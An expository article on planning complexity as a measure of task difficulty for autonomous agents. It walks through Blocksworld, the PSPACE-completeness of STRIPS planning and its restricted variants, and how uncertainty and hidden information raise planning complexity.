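# Planning complexity as a measure of task difficulty for autonomous agents

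## Planning tasks and the different meanings of difficulty

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Programs called planners schedule telescope observations, route deliveries and direct robots. Theorists study how much time and memory planning takes. They have proved that some kinds of planning are easy, while for others no known method stays practical as the problems grow. People who evaluate AI agents (systems that choose their own actions toward a goal, including language models that operate software tools) ask more loosely how hard a task is and whether a particular agent will complete it. Planning theory offers several ways to calculate difficulty from the task alone. Whether such a number predicts what an agent can do is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what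 "difficult" means.

### A task with three blocks

The standard toy problem is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks, and a hand that holds one block at a time. In one example, block A sits on B, B sits on C, and C sits on the table. The goal is to have C on A. The example comes from *Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on measuring the difficulty of single tasks.

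A fact is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as on(A,B) or clear(A). The fact clear(A) means that nothing sits on A. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. Blocksworld has four kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
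|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |

A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when the agent takes it, that ends in a state satisfying the goal. Here the plan is to unstack A from B, put A down, unstack B from C, put B down, pick up C, and stack C on A. Six actions is the minimum, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes one action to lift and one to place. The agent could easily go wrong after unstacking B from C, by stacking B on A instead of putting it down. This also frees C, but it covers A, so C can't be stacked there.

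In symbols, a task is a tuple ⟨F, I, O, G⟩: the facts, the facts true at the start, the actions, and the facts the goal requires. An action *a* is applicable in state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and taking it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where del(*a*) and add(*a*) are the facts it makes false and true. This formalism is called STRIPS, after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented. Their program used much richer world models, built from formulas of first-order logic, and reasoned about them with a theorem prover. The plain sets of facts are a later simplification.

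PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language in which people write such tasks for planners. One part of a PDDL description defines the kinds of fact and action, with variables in place of particular blocks. The other part gives the objects, start state and goal. For the three blocks, the second part is short:

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on a b) (on b c) (on-table c)
       (clear a) (handempty))
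(:goal (on c a))
```

A domain is the set of all tasks that share the same kinds of action. Tasks in the same domain can be very different. For example, *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training language models to correct their own mistakes, uses 9,132 tasks from the Blocksworld domain, with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 actions.

### Short descriptions, large state graphs

Three blocks give 16 possible facts. Each is either true or false, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 combinations. In general, *n* facts allow 2^*n* combinations. Most of these are physically impossible, such as A on B while B is on A, and only 22 are reachable from the start. With ten blocks, the PDDL text is only a line or two longer, but there are 121 facts, 200 possible actions and about 105 million reachable states.

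A planning task can be represented as a graph in which states are points and actions are arrows between them. Breadth-first search explores this state graph outward from the start, one step at a time, and the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest plan. It handles each point and arrow at most once, so it is fast relative to the size of the graph. However, *Principles of AI Planning* (Helmert, 2009) explains that the input is a compact description, a list of facts and actions, rather than the graph itself. Search that takes polynomial time in the size of the graph (time bounded by a fixed power of that size, such as *n*² or *n*³) can take exponential time in the size of the list. Hardness results about planning almost always refer to the compact description.

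Some planning tasks are hard because even the shortest plan takes too long to write down. For example, an agent might face a row of 30 switches, all off. It can turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. The switches act as a binary counter. Describing the task takes only 30 actions, one per switch, but turning every switch on takes 2^30 − 1 steps, which is more than a billion. This is the longest a shortest plan can be for a task with 30 true-or-false facts. With *n* such facts, the limit is 2^*n* − 1 actions, because a shortest plan never visits the same state twice.

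### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Two such problems in planning are deciding whether a task has any plan (plan existence) and deciding whether it has one of at most *K* actions (bounded plan existence). Helmert pairs them with the two practical versions of planning: satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan, and optimal planning, which requires a shortest or cheapest one.

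P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every possible group. coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers come with evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there no such group?" is a coNP question, because a single group proves that the answer is "no".

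PSPACE contains every problem an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it runs. This limit is generous because a program can reuse memory but not time. EXPTIME contains every problem solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length. P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. The class coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, and it will loop forever if it repeats one.

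Theorists compare problems using reductions, which are polynomial-time translations that turn every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A fast method for the second problem would therefore also solve the first quickly. For example, plan existence reduces to bounded plan existence. The translation leaves the task unchanged and sets *K* to 2^*n* − 1, which takes only *n* binary digits to write. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete.

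That does not prove that planning is slow. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, and Fortnow's post of 3 December 2026 treats P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. So the usual claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every STRIPS task holds only if P ≠ PSPACE. This is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP. Theorists have proved that P ≠ EXPTIME, however, so EXPTIME-complete problems certainly have no polynomial-time algorithm.

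Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that testing whether a logical formula is satisfiable takes time exponential in its number of variables. The PSPACE-completeness of planning does not rely on this hypothesis. Aaronson also reports proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Neither result settles P versus NP. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP went from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then to 96% after the proofs.

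The refutation also shows how little a result about the growth of running time can imply for any particular input. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm does nothing cleverer than exhaustive search until a formula has 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it tries all the possibilities on every formula that fits in any computer's memory.

Complexity classes describe infinite families of inputs, so a particular task cannot be PSPACE-complete. A program that simply prints the six actions above solves the three-block task in constant time, and a large enough table of stored solutions does the same for any single task or finite benchmark. The classes also describe the worst case, so a hard family can contain many easy tasks. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about.

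### Four things that people call difficult

When people say that planning is hard, they may be talking about a whole formalism, such as STRIPS. STRIPS is hard in the sense that no known efficient method solves all of its tasks. A domain within STRIPS can still be easy. In Blocksworld, for example, anyone can solve the tasks by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up.

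A domain's complexity class still doesn't distinguish between the tasks in it, so a three-block Blocksworld task gets the same label as a twelve-block one. *Novelty vs. Potential Heuristics* (Dold and Helmert, 2024) compares measures that assign a number to a single task. One is width, roughly the number of facts that a search has to track together. In the three-block example, a search that tracks only "the hand holds C" can't distinguish the good route from the one where B has ended up on A, so it has to track "the hand holds C and A is clear".

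All of this concerns the task's structure, meaning its states, its actions and the routes between them, but difficulty for a given agent can also depend on how the task is worded. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) progressively renamed the predicates in Blocksworld tasks, which are the words such as "on" and "clear" from which the facts are built. Every state, action and shortest plan stayed the same, so the renaming makes no difference to a breadth-first search. A language model, however, produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names and only 40% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused to attempt a task, but after the renaming more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions whose preconditions did not hold.

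### Four tests for a measure

A difficulty measure for evaluating agents should meet four criteria. An evaluator should be able to define it before trying any agent on the task. Its values should mean the same thing in different domains. A program should be able to calculate it with a reasonable amount of compute. And agents should fail more often as it rises.

Many current measures of task difficulty are poorly suited to explaining why agents fail. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some researchers count steps, tools or calls, while others calibrate difficulty on the performance of strong models or humans. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) calibrates difficulty on models. It ran five models five times on each of 381 web-browsing tasks and labelled a task "Easy" only if all 25 runs succeeded. This is a sensible way to find tasks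 where an added planning module might help, which was the paper's purpose, but the labels can't explain the agents' failures because they are derived from them. Human completion time avoids this circularity when the agent under test is an AI system, but *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) argues that it mixes the demands of the task with differences in people's ability.

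Plan length is an obvious alternative, but it depends on how whoever wrote the task defined the actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes plan length among the ingredients of goal complexity, which it calls intuitive but "difficult to articulate". If one "move" action combined lifting and placing, the three-block plan would shrink from six actions to three, though the blocks would be the same. The introductory example in Debnath and colleagues does count stacking one table block on another as a single action, whereas the four actions above require two. Comparing plan lengths across domains, such as Blocksworld and delivery, is even less reliable. Counting objects doesn't solve the problem either, and Debnath and colleagues note that existing difficulty estimates based on problem size, domain identity or domain-specific classifiers do not transfer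 to domains with unfamiliar vocabulary.

Measuring difficulty can also take a lot of computation. The direct way to learn the length of a shortest plan is to find one, which means solving the task to learn how hard it is. Debnath and colleagues generated 200 Blocksworld tasks and ran breadth-first search on each within a fixed budget. The search solved 126, leaving the other 74 without a difficulty value. Width can also be hard to compute. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task's width is at most a given number is, in general, as hard as planning.

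Evaluators most need a measure of difficulty to predict whether agents will succeed. The renaming experiment shows how a purely structural measure can fail to do this, because renaming leaves the measure unchanged but lowers the success rate by more than a third. A deeper obstacle may be that planning depends on more than one ability, so tasks cannot be placed on a single scale of difficulty. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of ability to the answers of several families of language models on a set of planning questions, and found two main abilities. One is judging whether an action applies and what it changes. The other is working out which goals are reachable and what any plan must achieve along the way. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but had comparatively little effect on the second.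 If this is right, two agents with different strengths can rank the same tasks differently by difficulty, and no single number per task will predict the failures of both.

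## Why planning with full information is PSPACE-complete

Planning is hard even in its simplest setting, where the agent knows the whole start state and each action has exactly one outcome. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. The proof has to show membership, by giving an algorithm that decides plan existence with polynomial memory, and hardness, by translating every problem in PSPACE into a planning task.

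### Deciding plan existence with little memory

If a task with *n* facts has a plan, it has one of at most 2^*n* − 1 actions. Storing a plan that long could take exponential memory, so the algorithm has to work without storing it. Helmert does this by choosing one action at a time:

1. Set the current state to the start state, and set a counter to *K*, the largest number of actions allowed.
2. If the current state satisfies the goal, answer "yes".
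3. If the counter is at zero, fail. Otherwise guess an action, and fail if its preconditions do not hold.
4. Apply the action, subtract one from the counter and return to step 2.

At any moment the algorithm stores one state, which takes *n* bits, and one counter, which takes at most *n* more. It discards each action after applying it. The algorithm decides plan existence when *K* is 2^*n* − 1, and bounded plan existence when *K* is smaller. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives a version for actions with different costs, which subtracts each action's cost from a budget.

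The algorithm is nondeterministic because step 3 guesses. Its answer counts as "yes" if at least one sequence of guesses leads to "yes", and no real computer can guess in this sense. But by Savitch's theorem, an ordinary machine can decide whatever a nondeterministic machine can decide with polynomial memory, using roughly the square of that memory, which is still polynomial.

Bylander describes a procedure for checking whether state *T* is reachable from state *S* in at most *N* actions. It tries every possible state *M* as a halfway point, calling itself once to check whether *M* is reachable from *S* in at most *N*/2 actions and again to check the same for *T* from *M*. When *N* is 1, it checks whether the two states are the same or a single action connects them. The second call can reuse the memory of the first. Since *N* starts at about 2^*n* and halves each time, the calls are never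 nested more than about *n* deep, and each level stores only a few states and a number. The total memory therefore grows as *n*².

The procedure is extremely slow. The three-block task has 16 facts, so the procedure needs only about a thousand bits of memory, but it could make up to about 10^82 one-step checks for a single target state. Breadth-first search only has to explore the 22 reachable states. The procedure is impractical for planning, but it still proves membership because PSPACE limits only memory.

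### Turning a computation into a planning task

The hardness proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits at one cell. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of modes. (Textbooks call these "states", but here that word already means a set of facts.) For each mode and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next mode. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a Turing machine that solves it on a tape whose length is polynomial in the length of the input. The proof turns this machine and its input into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the machine accepts the input.

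For example, a small machine can check whether a row of 1s has even length. It starts at the leftmost cell in the mode "even". Whenever it reads a 1, it erases the 1, moves right and switches from "even" to "odd" or from "odd" to "even". If it reads a blank in the mode "even", it switches to "accept". If it reads a blank in the mode "odd", no rule applies and it stops without accepting.

On a tape of three cells, Helmert's encoding of this machine has 14 facts. Three give the mode, and six give the contents of the cells, since each cell can hold a 1 or a blank. The other five give the position of the head, which can also be just off either end of the tape. Each rule has one action per cell, so the three rules below produce nine actions, where *i* is cell 1, 2 or 3.

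| Rule | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, reads 1 | mode even, head at *i*, cell *i* holds 1 | mode odd, head at *i*+1, cell *i* blank | mode even, head at *i*, cell *i* holds 1 |
| odd, reads 1 | mode odd, head at *i*, cell *i* holds 1 | mode even, head at *i*+1, cell *i* blank | mode odd, head at *i*, cell *i* holds 1 |
| even, reads blank | mode even, head at *i*, cell *i* blank | mode accept, head at *i*+1 | mode even, head at *i* |

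The goal is the single fact "mode accept". If the input is two 1s, the task has a plan of three actions:

| | Mode | Head at | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | even | 1 | 1 | 1 | blank |
| After "even, reads 1" at cell 1 | odd | 2 | blank | 1 | blank |
| After "odd, reads 1" at cell 2 | even | 3 | blank | blank | blank |
| After "even, reads blank" at cell 3 | accept | 4 | blank | blank | blank |

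If the input is a single 1, one action puts the machine in the mode "odd" at a blank cell. None of the nine actions applies there, so the task has no plan.

The same method works for any machine. With *m* modes, *s* symbols and *p* cells, the task has *m* + (*p* + 2) + *ps* facts and *p* actions for each rule. The machine is the same for every input, so the task grows only linearly with the length of the tape. The number of possible tape contents, *s*^*p*, grows exponentially, and the machine may run through a large share of them before it stops. A program can write out the task in polynomial time, so the translation is a reduction and plan existence is PSPACE-hard.

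In these tasks, the mode, the head's position and the symbol there determine the next step, so at most one action is applicable in any state the agent can reach. Even so, no known method can always tell in polynomial time whether the single path leads to the goal. An evaluator who measured difficulty by the number of options at each step would still rate all of these tasks as trivial.

Bylander's own encoding splits each machine step into three smaller actions. The first combines the mode, position and symbol into a single fact, the second rewrites the symbol, and the third moves the head and sets the new mode. Each action has at most two preconditions and changes at most two facts, while every action in the earlier Blocksworld table changes four or five. Plan existence is therefore PSPACE-complete even when all actions stay within these limits.

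### A counter with one action per bit

With three switches, the state of the binary counter described earlier is a three-digit number, where *x*₁ is the rightmost digit. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, build the counter with one action per bit:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | none | *x*₁ | none |
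| *a*₂ | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ |
| *a*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂ | *x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂ |

(Their version also requires a bit to be off before an action turns it on, which makes no difference to the shortest plan.)

Starting from 000, the plan *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁ passes through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 and ends at 111. Getting from 0 to 7 takes at least seven actions, because an action that turns on a bit raises the number by exactly one, and an action whose bit is already on never raises it.

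For *n* bits, the agent must first turn on the lower *n* − 1 bits, because *aₙ* requires all of them. Then *aₙ* turns them all off, and the agent must turn them on again. The length of the shortest plan is therefore *L*(*n*) = 2*L*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since *L*(1) = 1, this gives *L*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1, which is the maximum length of a shortest plan for *n* bits.

Plans can still be long when each action changes only one fact. Bäckström and Jonsson describe a second counter that uses Gray code, an ordering of the binary numbers in which neighbours differ in a single digit. Its 2*n* actions connect the states in a single line. The start state is at one end, so reaching the other end takes 2^*n* − 1 steps.

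However, a task with a long plan can be easy to solve. In the counter task, the agent only has to keep turning on the rightmost switch that is off, and a plan obviously exists. *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1995) makes a similar point about the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The length of its shortest plan is quick to calculate, but writing out the plan takes exponential time because the plan is exponentially long.

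The counter's plan also has a short description, which uses one macro, a named sequence of actions, for each bit. Macro 1 is *a*₁, and macro *k* is macro *k* − 1, then *aₖ*, then macro *k* − 1 again. Thirty macros describe the whole plan for 30 switches. Bäckström and Jonsson investigated whether every solvable task has a plan with a short description, using macros or any other method. They concluded that this is unlikely if a program must also be able to read off the actions efficiently.

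### What changes when plans have to be short

When plan length is bounded by a fixed polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether a plan exists is in NP. A program can carry out a proposed plan's actions one by one and check in polynomial time that they reach the goal.

Finding a short plan can still be hard. Bylander shows this with a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause is satisfied if at least one of its conditions holds, and it has up to three, such as "*u*₁ is true" or "*u*₂ is false". In the planning task, each variable has one action that sets it to true and another that sets it to false, and the agent cannot take both. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once the agent has made a choice that satisfies it, and the goal is to mark every clause. With *v* variables and *c* clauses, the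 plan needs at most *v* + *c* actions, but nobody knows an efficient way to make the right choices in every case. In the Turing machine tasks, by contrast, the agent has no choices to make, but the plan may be exponentially long.

An upper limit on plan length does not by itself bring the problem into NP. In bounded plan existence, the limit *K* is part of the input, and a limit of one billion takes only 30 binary digits to write. A plan of that length is too long to check in time polynomial in the length of the input. In *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal* (2011), Bäckström and Jonsson propose writing *K* as a row of *K* ones instead, so that the input is at least as long as the plan. The problem is then NP-complete if checking an action takes polynomial time.

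They do this because the usual classification hides important differences. They prove that plan existence stays PSPACE-complete even if working out the result of a single action is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The label is therefore the same whether a task needs a billion trivial steps or a few steps that each take enormous computation. When *K* is written as a row of ones, the classification depends on how hard the individual steps are. That distinction would matter to anyone comparing tasks for agents, since one agent may have to make many simple moves while another has to predict the result of running a complicated program.

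The difference between NP and PSPACE also affects planners that translate tasks into logical formulas and pass them to a program that solves 3SAT and similar problems. Helmert and Röger note that no polynomial-time translation into a problem in NP can work for all planning tasks unless NP = PSPACE. Such planners typically set a maximum plan length and increase it if the search fails.

### Restricting the actions

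Bylander also asked how simple the actions have to be before planning becomes easy. The table below gives the main results. An action "without deletes" makes no fact false. Bylander allows negative preconditions and goals, which require a fact to be false, as well as the usual positive ones.

| Preconditions per action | Effects per action | Is there a plan? | Is there a plan of at most *K* actions? |
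|---|---|---|---|
| any | any | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| at most 2, all positive | at most 2 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| any | 1 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| at most 1 | any | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| any | any, without deletes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| at most 1 | 1, without deletes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| any, all positive | any, without deletes | in P | NP-complete |
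| any, all positive | 1 | in P | NP-complete |
| none | any | in P | NP-complete |
| at most 1, with a fixed number of goal facts | any | in P | in P |

Deletes allow plans to become exponentially long. Without them, a fact stays true once an action has made it true, so each useful action adds at least one new fact and a plan never needs more than *n* actions. The problem is then in NP, but negative preconditions can still make it hard. In the 3SAT task, for example, choosing "true" for a variable permanently rules out choosing "false".

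If there are no negative preconditions either, and the goal only requires facts to be true, no action can make the goal unreachable or block another action. A program can keep applying every applicable action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goal holds. Many planners use this simplified version of a task to estimate how far away the goal is.

Planning is also easy when every action has only positive preconditions and a single effect, even if that effect makes a fact false. Suppose a plan contains an action that makes *p* false, followed immediately by one that makes a different fact *q* true. The two can be swapped. *p* may then still be true when the second action runs, and *q* is already true when the first runs, but an extra true fact cannot block an action whose preconditions are all positive. If the second action instead makes *p* true again, the first is unnecessary.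 Repeating these changes produces a plan that first makes facts true and then makes facts false, and Bylander gives a polynomial-time algorithm that searches for plans of this form. A slightly modified Blocksworld fits the restriction.

The result in the last row of the table relies on working backwards from the goal. If each action has at most one precondition, achieving a goal fact requires at most one earlier fact. A goal of *g* facts therefore never expands into more than *g* subgoals, and a program can search all the combinations in polynomial time when *g* is fixed. With two preconditions per action, one subgoal can become two, then four, and so on.

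Bylander considered these restrictions too severe for most interesting domains and called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". But the restrictions concern only the form of individual actions. Bylander suggested that properties of whole tasks, such as whether an agent can achieve the goals one after another, might better explain why some planning is easy.

Bylander left open the case where actions have one effect and a fixed number of preconditions, and speculated that complexity would rise with that number through a series of classes between NP and PSPACE. Jonsson, Jonsson and Lööw (2013), in *Limitations of Acyclic Causal Graphs for Planning*, showed that two preconditions are enough for PSPACE-completeness. Their original construction, which allowed more preconditions, forces the agent to run through all 2ⁿ settings of *n* variables in nested loops. They also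 tested planners on some of these tasks, and the best, LAMA 2011, solved the loops only up to *n* = 4, where the shortest plan has 200 actions. They attribute the difficulty to the many dead ends, states from which the goal is no longer reachable.

The case of one precondition and one effect is NP-hard, but it is still unknown whether it belongs to NP. It would if every solvable task had a plan of polynomial length. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) found by exhaustive computer search that the hardest solvable tasks need 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six. The limits for general tasks are 31 and 63, so these plans seem to grow more slowly. For 16 or more facts, they proved only that, under a mild condition on the actions, a shortest plan misses at least a quarter of the states, which still allows plans of exponential length.

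### Tasks written with variables

Bylander's theorem assumes that the input lists every fact and action separately. PDDL descriptions are more compact because they use variables. If a kind of fact has *k* arguments and there are *m* objects, a single line of the description can stand for *m*^*k* facts. With two objects and ten arguments, that line stands for 1,024 facts, which have 2^1024 combinations of true and false. An eleventh argument doubles the number of facts and squares the number of combinations.

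A description with variables can therefore define exponentially many facts, and the number of states is exponential in the number of facts. Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence for such tasks is EXPSPACE-complete, where EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Unlike for STRIPS, we know that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, because EXPSPACE contains EXPTIME.

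Variables make the other cases harder too. The class NEXPTIME in this table is the exponential counterpart of NP. It contains the problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check in exponential time.

| Restriction on actions | Facts listed separately: is there a plan? | With variables: is there a plan? | With variables: is there a plan of at most *K* actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
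| none | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| no deletes | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| no deletes, no negative preconditions | in P | EXPTIME-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

In the first row, limiting the plan's length makes the problem no harder and probably easier, because NEXPTIME lies within EXPSPACE. Without a limit, the shortest plan can be doubly exponential in the length of the input. A limit written in binary rules out such plans, since a number with *d* binary digits is less than 2^*d*. STRIPS has no such plans to rule out, because its shortest plans are at most exponentially long.

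Writing a given task with variables does not make it harder, even though the complexity class is higher. Nau (2012), in *Complexity of Classical Planning*, explains that complexity looks lower for tasks that list every fact because the input can be exponentially longer, which makes the same running time a smaller function of the input's length. Erol and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every task, whether a plan exists if the language also allows function symbols, which can build an endless supply of new objects (the successor of *a*, the successor of that, and so on).

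In practice, people usually work within one domain at a time, which removes the extra exponential. The kinds of fact and action are then fixed, so the number of arguments each takes cannot grow with the task. In Blocksworld, no fact or action involves more than two blocks, so the number of facts and actions grows only with the square of the number of blocks. A program can list them all in polynomial time, producing an ordinary STRIPS task. Erol and colleagues conclude that plan existence in any fixed domain is in PSPACE.

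Some fixed domains are as hard as STRIPS. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) gives one domain that can express every STRIPS task. The facts and actions of the original task become objects in the new one, and a fixed set of actions simulates each original action by checking its preconditions and applying its effects, one fact at a time. A variant does the same with one action scheme, provided there is a fixed limit on the number of preconditions and effects of each original action. Bylander's Turing machine encoding stays within such a limit, so even a domain with one action scheme can be PSPACE-complete. Nau notes that most well-known domains are much easier for someone who can write an algorithm specifically for them.

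## How uncertainty, hidden information and several agents raise the complexity

Bylander's PSPACE-completeness result applies to an agent that knows the start state and whose actions always work. Agents in warehouses, offices and computer systems often have incomplete knowledge of the start state and actions that can fail.

A robot stands in a hall that leads to three rooms. A package is in room 3, and the robot must bring it to the hall. The robot can go to any room or to the hall, grasp the package if it is in the same place, and put it down. If the robot knows where the package is, four actions are enough: go to room 3, grasp the package, go to the hall, and put the package down.

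Unless stated otherwise, the input to each variant below is a compact description that lists facts and actions one by one, as in STRIPS. The complexity classes for these variants, from smallest to largest, are PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME, EXPSPACE and 2-EXPTIME. 2-EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2^*n*) steps.

### Actions with uncertain outcomes

Suppose the gripper sometimes slips, but the robot can always see where the package is. No fixed sequence of actions is sure to work, because nobody knows in advance how many attempts the robot will need. The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives the next action based on what it has observed. Here the policy is to keep grasping until the package is in the gripper, then carry it to the hall.

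The decision problem is whether any policy reaches the goal with probability 1. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) gives the example of rolling a die until it shows six. The roller might never get a six, but the probability of that is zero, so the policy counts as a solution. A policy fails only if it can lead to a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

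This problem is EXPTIME-complete. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved this for the version that requires a sufficient probability of success. Rintanen's proof shows more clearly why the complexity rises from PSPACE. When actions are reliable, a plan is a single path, but when they are not, the agent needs a policy that handles every outcome. It has to find one good action at each step, and every possible result of that action has to lead to the goal.

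An alternating Turing machine has the same two kinds of step. At a "some" step, it accepts if at least one of its possible next steps leads to acceptance, and at an "all" step, only if all of them do. With polynomial memory, such machines can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. Rintanen translates a "some" step into several deterministic actions, from which the agent picks one, and an "all" step into one action with several possible outcomes.

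Deciding whether a policy exists is in EXPTIME because a program has time to write out all 2^*n* states. It starts by treating every state as safe. In each round, it removes the states from which the agent cannot reach the goal using only actions whose outcomes are all safe states, and it stops when a round removes none. A policy exists if the start state is still in the safe set. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the running time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of facts.

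### Planning without looking

Now suppose the gripper is reliable, but the robot has no sensors and the package could be in any of the three rooms. Grasping does nothing if the package is in another room. The robot can still succeed by trying to grasp the package in every room, which takes eight actions.

| Actions taken | Where the package could be |
|---|---|
| none | room 1, room 2 or room 3 |
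| go to room 1, grasp | gripper, room 2 or room 3 |
| go to room 2, grasp | gripper or room 3 |
| go to room 3, grasp | gripper |
| go to the hall, put down | hall |

Each row of the table describes a belief state, the set of states that are possible given what the agent has done and observed. The plan works because it ends in a belief state where every state satisfies the goal. Researchers call this conformant planning.

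When information is hidden, the planner has to search over sets of states. With *n* facts there are 2^*n* states and 2^(2^*n*) sets of states. Three facts give 8 states and 256 sets. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and the number of sets has 309 digits.

Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, proved that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete. To show that the problem is in EXPSPACE, the guessing algorithm for STRIPS can be adapted to store a belief state instead of a single state alongside its counter. An action turns each belief state into exactly one belief state, even when the action has several possible outcomes, so a shortest plan never visits the same belief state twice. One belief state can contain exponentially many states, and the counter may have to reach 2^(2^*n*), so both take exponential memory.

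The hardness proof needs a planning task that simulates a Turing machine with an exponentially long tape. Bylander's encoding uses separate facts for every cell, which would make the task far too large. Rintanen's task stores the contents of only one cell, the "watched" cell, and the planner does not know which cell that is. Thirty facts are enough to encode the watched cell's position on a tape of a billion cells.

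At each step the plan has to include an action that names the symbol under the machine's head. The symbol must be correct for the action to be applicable when the head is at the watched cell, but any symbol is allowed elsewhere. A plan that names a wrong symbol for a cell will fail in the case where that cell is the watched one. Since a valid plan has to work in every possible case, it must be right about all billion cells. The task can therefore represent a billion cells of memory by tracking only one cell, whose position is hidden.

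In Haslum and Jonsson's proof, each action adds a letter to a string, and the agent must build a string that a given text pattern does not match. The pattern can include repeat counts written in binary, so a short pattern can describe very long strings.

Haslum and Jonsson showed that planning with an unknown start state drops to PSPACE-complete when every action has the same effects wherever it applies. A program then only has to track, for each fact, whether the actions so far have made it true, made it false or left it alone. The robot's grasp doesn't meet this condition, because its effect depends on where the package is. The problem is also PSPACE-complete when every unknown fact stays independent of the others. The robot example doesn't meet that condition either, because ruling out rooms 1 and 2 reveals that the package is in room 3.

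### Looking while acting

Now suppose the robot has a camera that shows only the room it is in. It can go to room 1 and grasp the package if it is there, or otherwise try room 2, and so on. This takes between four and six actions, compared with eight for the blind robot. A plan that branches on observations is called a contingent plan.

Rintanen proved that deciding whether a contingent plan reaches the goal with probability 1 is 2-EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof combines the two earlier ones, using a watched cell to imitate an exponentially long tape and actions with uncertain outcomes to imitate the "all" steps. Doubly exponential time is enough because a program can treat each belief state as an ordinary state and use the EXPTIME method. An action followed by an observation leads to one of several belief states, depending on what the agent sees. The method takes time polynomial in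 the number of belief states, which is doubly exponential in the number of facts.

If all actions are reliable, as they are in this version of the package task, the problem is only EXPSPACE-complete. A reliable action takes each possible state to exactly one state, and an observation can only divide the possibilities into groups. The robot starts with three possibilities. After it looks in room 1, one branch of the plan handles one of them and the other handles two. The total across all branches never exceeds three, however much the plan branches. When outcomes are uncertain, this limit disappears because each branch can gain new possibilities.

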